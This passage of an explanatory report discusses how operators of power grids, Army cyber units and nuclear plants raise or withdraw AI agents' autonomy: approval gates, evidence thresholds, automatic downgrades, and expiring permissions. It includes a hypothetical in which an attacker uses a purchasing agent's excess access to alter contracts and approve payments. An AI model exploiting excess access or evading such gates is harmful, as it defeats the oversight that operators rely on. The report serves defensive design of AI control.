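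For grid control, more frequent emergencies would justify more standing access, as in the worked example, and so would a narrower system. Bye describes a machine-learning controller that successfully managed the level of a tank in the chemical industry, where a conventional controller could not be used. Engineers can test such a controller for its one job because it has few inputs and outputs, and a separate safety system can deal with its failures. The case for giving it permanent access is therefore much stronger than the case for a general-purpose agent.

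Grid operators mostly use AI at the lower levels of readiness. The California ISO, which runs most of California's grid, uses agents to review requests to take power plants and lines out of service. Khuhro (2026), in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, says the agents analyse more than 500 requests in under eight minutes each night, while people make the final decision. Khuhro works for the company that built the system, and his article gives no error rate. The arrangement still suits the role, because staff get a fast analysis without letting the agents switch any equipment.

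Even in logistics, which looks less dangerous, an AI system with only read access can produce secret information. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, a security company's sales executive imagines an AI system with access to separate records on maintenance, supplies, equipment and deployments. If asked which units will struggle over the next 60 days, it could combine these records into a list of weaknesses that no single document contained. The operator should therefore limit which records one agent can combine. Whether an agent should need approval to place orders depends on how much each unit has in stock. A day's wait for approval hardly matters to a unit with ten days of fuel, but it could stop one with enough for only a few hours.

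### Earning more autonomy

An operator should start an agent at a low level of readiness and raise that level as evidence supports it, as the May 2026 guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners recommends. For utilities, the trade magazine POWER suggests starting with a digital twin, a working model of the system with no physical connection to the grid. The agent could then monitor the real grid and make recommendations, later act with approval, and finally act without it.

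How much evidence an army needs before it lets an agent act without approval depends on the action. Suppose the army will accept 1 unit of loss a year from each kind of action. Its agent isolates 1,000 laptops a year, and each wrong isolation causes a loss of 0.01 units, so the army can tolerate an error rate of 10%. About 30 supervised isolations without an error would be enough to show that the agent meets this limit. The agent also isolates 20 servers a year, and each mistake causes a loss of 5 units. The error rate for servers therefore has to be below 1%, and showing that takes about 300 supervised isolations without an error, or 15 years of real cases. The army would have to rely on simulations or keep requiring approval for server isolations.

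Short trials are weak evidence of how often rare events happen. The U.S. Army says it wants to pilot new cyber defence tools within 30 to 90 days and field them shortly afterwards. A tool that made no serious mistakes in 90 days could still make one every 30 days on average.

Lowering a level should be much easier than raising it, because an unnecessary reduction usually costs only some delay. An operator could write its rules down in advance:

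| Event | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| The agent completes the required number of supervised runs | One named action moves up a grade | A board independent of the team that uses the agent |
| The model, its training or its tools change | The agent goes back to needing approval until it passes its tests again | Nobody, because it is automatic |
| The agent does something unexplained | It loses write access until engineers find the cause | Software, or anyone on shift |
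| A stand-down drill fails | It loses write access until a drill succeeds | Nobody, because it is automatic |

In roles such as missile defence, where losing the system is itself dangerous, the fallback has to be running before any of these reductions takes effect.

### Task Force Lexington

Task Force Lexington, the unit that Army Cyber Command set up in April 2026 to build AI agents, is trying to raise their autonomy step by step. It has about eight to ten members and built its first agents in around 45 days, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'* (2026). The command treats an agent much like a recruit. AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* (2026) describes how each agent gets a work role and a job qualification record, trains for the role, and then goes on a mission while a person watches.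 An agent that makes a mistake goes back for retraining.

Ceder reports that a governance board decides whether an agent may do a task unsupervised. In mid-October all the work still had a person in the loop, but the command's head, Lieutenant General Eubank, has asked how to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time". The Army does not appear to have published how many clean missions an agent needs before it can work unsupervised, or what would make the board withdraw a permission.

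The command sensibly judges agents task by task, starts them in a sandbox, and leaves the decision to people. But the comparison with recruits has limits, because every copy of an agent has the same flaws. Retraining also makes an agent's earlier record less useful, because the agent may behave differently afterwards. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for Britain's nuclear regulator, considers this problem in systems that keep learning while in use. To establish that such a system is safe, its owner would have to show that every possible change in its behaviour is safe, which, according to the report, is probably infeasible in most cases. Lexington's retraining happens between missions, so the command can avoid the problem by repeating the agent's tests each time.

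The Army is also considering different levels for peace and war. After its April exercise, Pugh suggested that the Army might accept more risk during a conflict, and Eubank said his staff needed to work out a "risk acceptance continuum", according to Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*. The US military's joint Cyber Command is also testing several degrees of human oversight but has ruled out fully autonomous deployment, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026).

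The expected-loss formula partly supports a higher level of readiness in wartime, since war brings more urgent needs. But mistakes do more harm then, and an enemy will be trying to cause them. If the Army only loosens its limits once fighting starts, it will have no record of how its agents perform at the new level. It should test the wartime settings in peacetime exercises, decide who can order them, and make them expire after a few days unless a commander renews them.

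Nuclear regulators have less experience with agents but classify them more clearly. The joint paper by the three regulators places AI systems on a grid by how serious a failure would be and how autonomous the system is. As autonomy grows, people have less time to catch a fault. Even a system that only gives advice can cause trouble. In the regulators' example, one recommends less maintenance on a reactor's turbine, which might then trip more often and shut down the reactor, putting extra demands on its safety systems.

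The grid is a set of principles, not a requirement. In 2024 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviewed its rules and more than 500 guides and found them generally sufficient for AI, with some gaps. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the largest group of affected guides is based on people carrying out periodic tests and monitoring. That gap matters because those checks would supply much of the evidence for raising or lowering a readiness level. The industry has had little need to resolve it so far. Slider and Voelsing (2025), in *Nuclear Industry Use of AI*, reported hundreds of uses at nuclear plants, many of which just help staff find information.

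### When nothing has gone wrong for a while

An approval gate slows work every day, and nobody sees the accidents it prevents, so after a quiet year managers will be tempted to remove it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a similar process at NASA in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). On several flights, hot gas had damaged the seals in the space shuttle's boosters. Each time the shuttle returned safely, engineers and managers grew more willing to accept the damage. In 1986 a seal failed and seven astronauts died. In experiments, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008) likewise found that people who knew about earlier near misses made riskier choices than people who didn't.

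A period without mistakes is usually only weak evidence of safety. Suppose the grid engineers give their estimate of one mistake in 50 years as much weight as 50 years of experience. After three more years without a mistake, their estimate becomes one in 53 years, and the expected loss from mistakes under standing access falls from 10 units to about 9.4, which is still more than the 7 units for access on request.

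Those three years would be even weaker evidence about the agent if it had been working behind an approval gate, because the good record would reflect the reviewers' work as well as the agent's. To judge the agent alone, the company should count the requests that reviewers refused and work out what would have happened if those requests had been approved. If reviewers refused none of the agent's 3,000 requests but caught the bad requests the company planted to test them, the company has a good argument for loosening the gate on that kind of action.

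Access can also grow without anyone deciding to expand it. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a hypothetical company that checks its purchasing agent's permissions only when it first installs the agent. Other agents gradually come to rely on the purchasing agent's output, and an attacker later uses its excessive access to alter contracts and approve payments. Real utilities may be developing a similar reliance on AI. A New York audit of utilities' use of AI cited their "growing dependency" on it as a risk, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

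An operator can resist this drift by making every raised permission expire, say after six months, unless the board renews it. The people who want to keep the permission then have to show why the agent still needs it and how the agent has used it. If they are too busy to make the case, the agent goes back to asking for approval.
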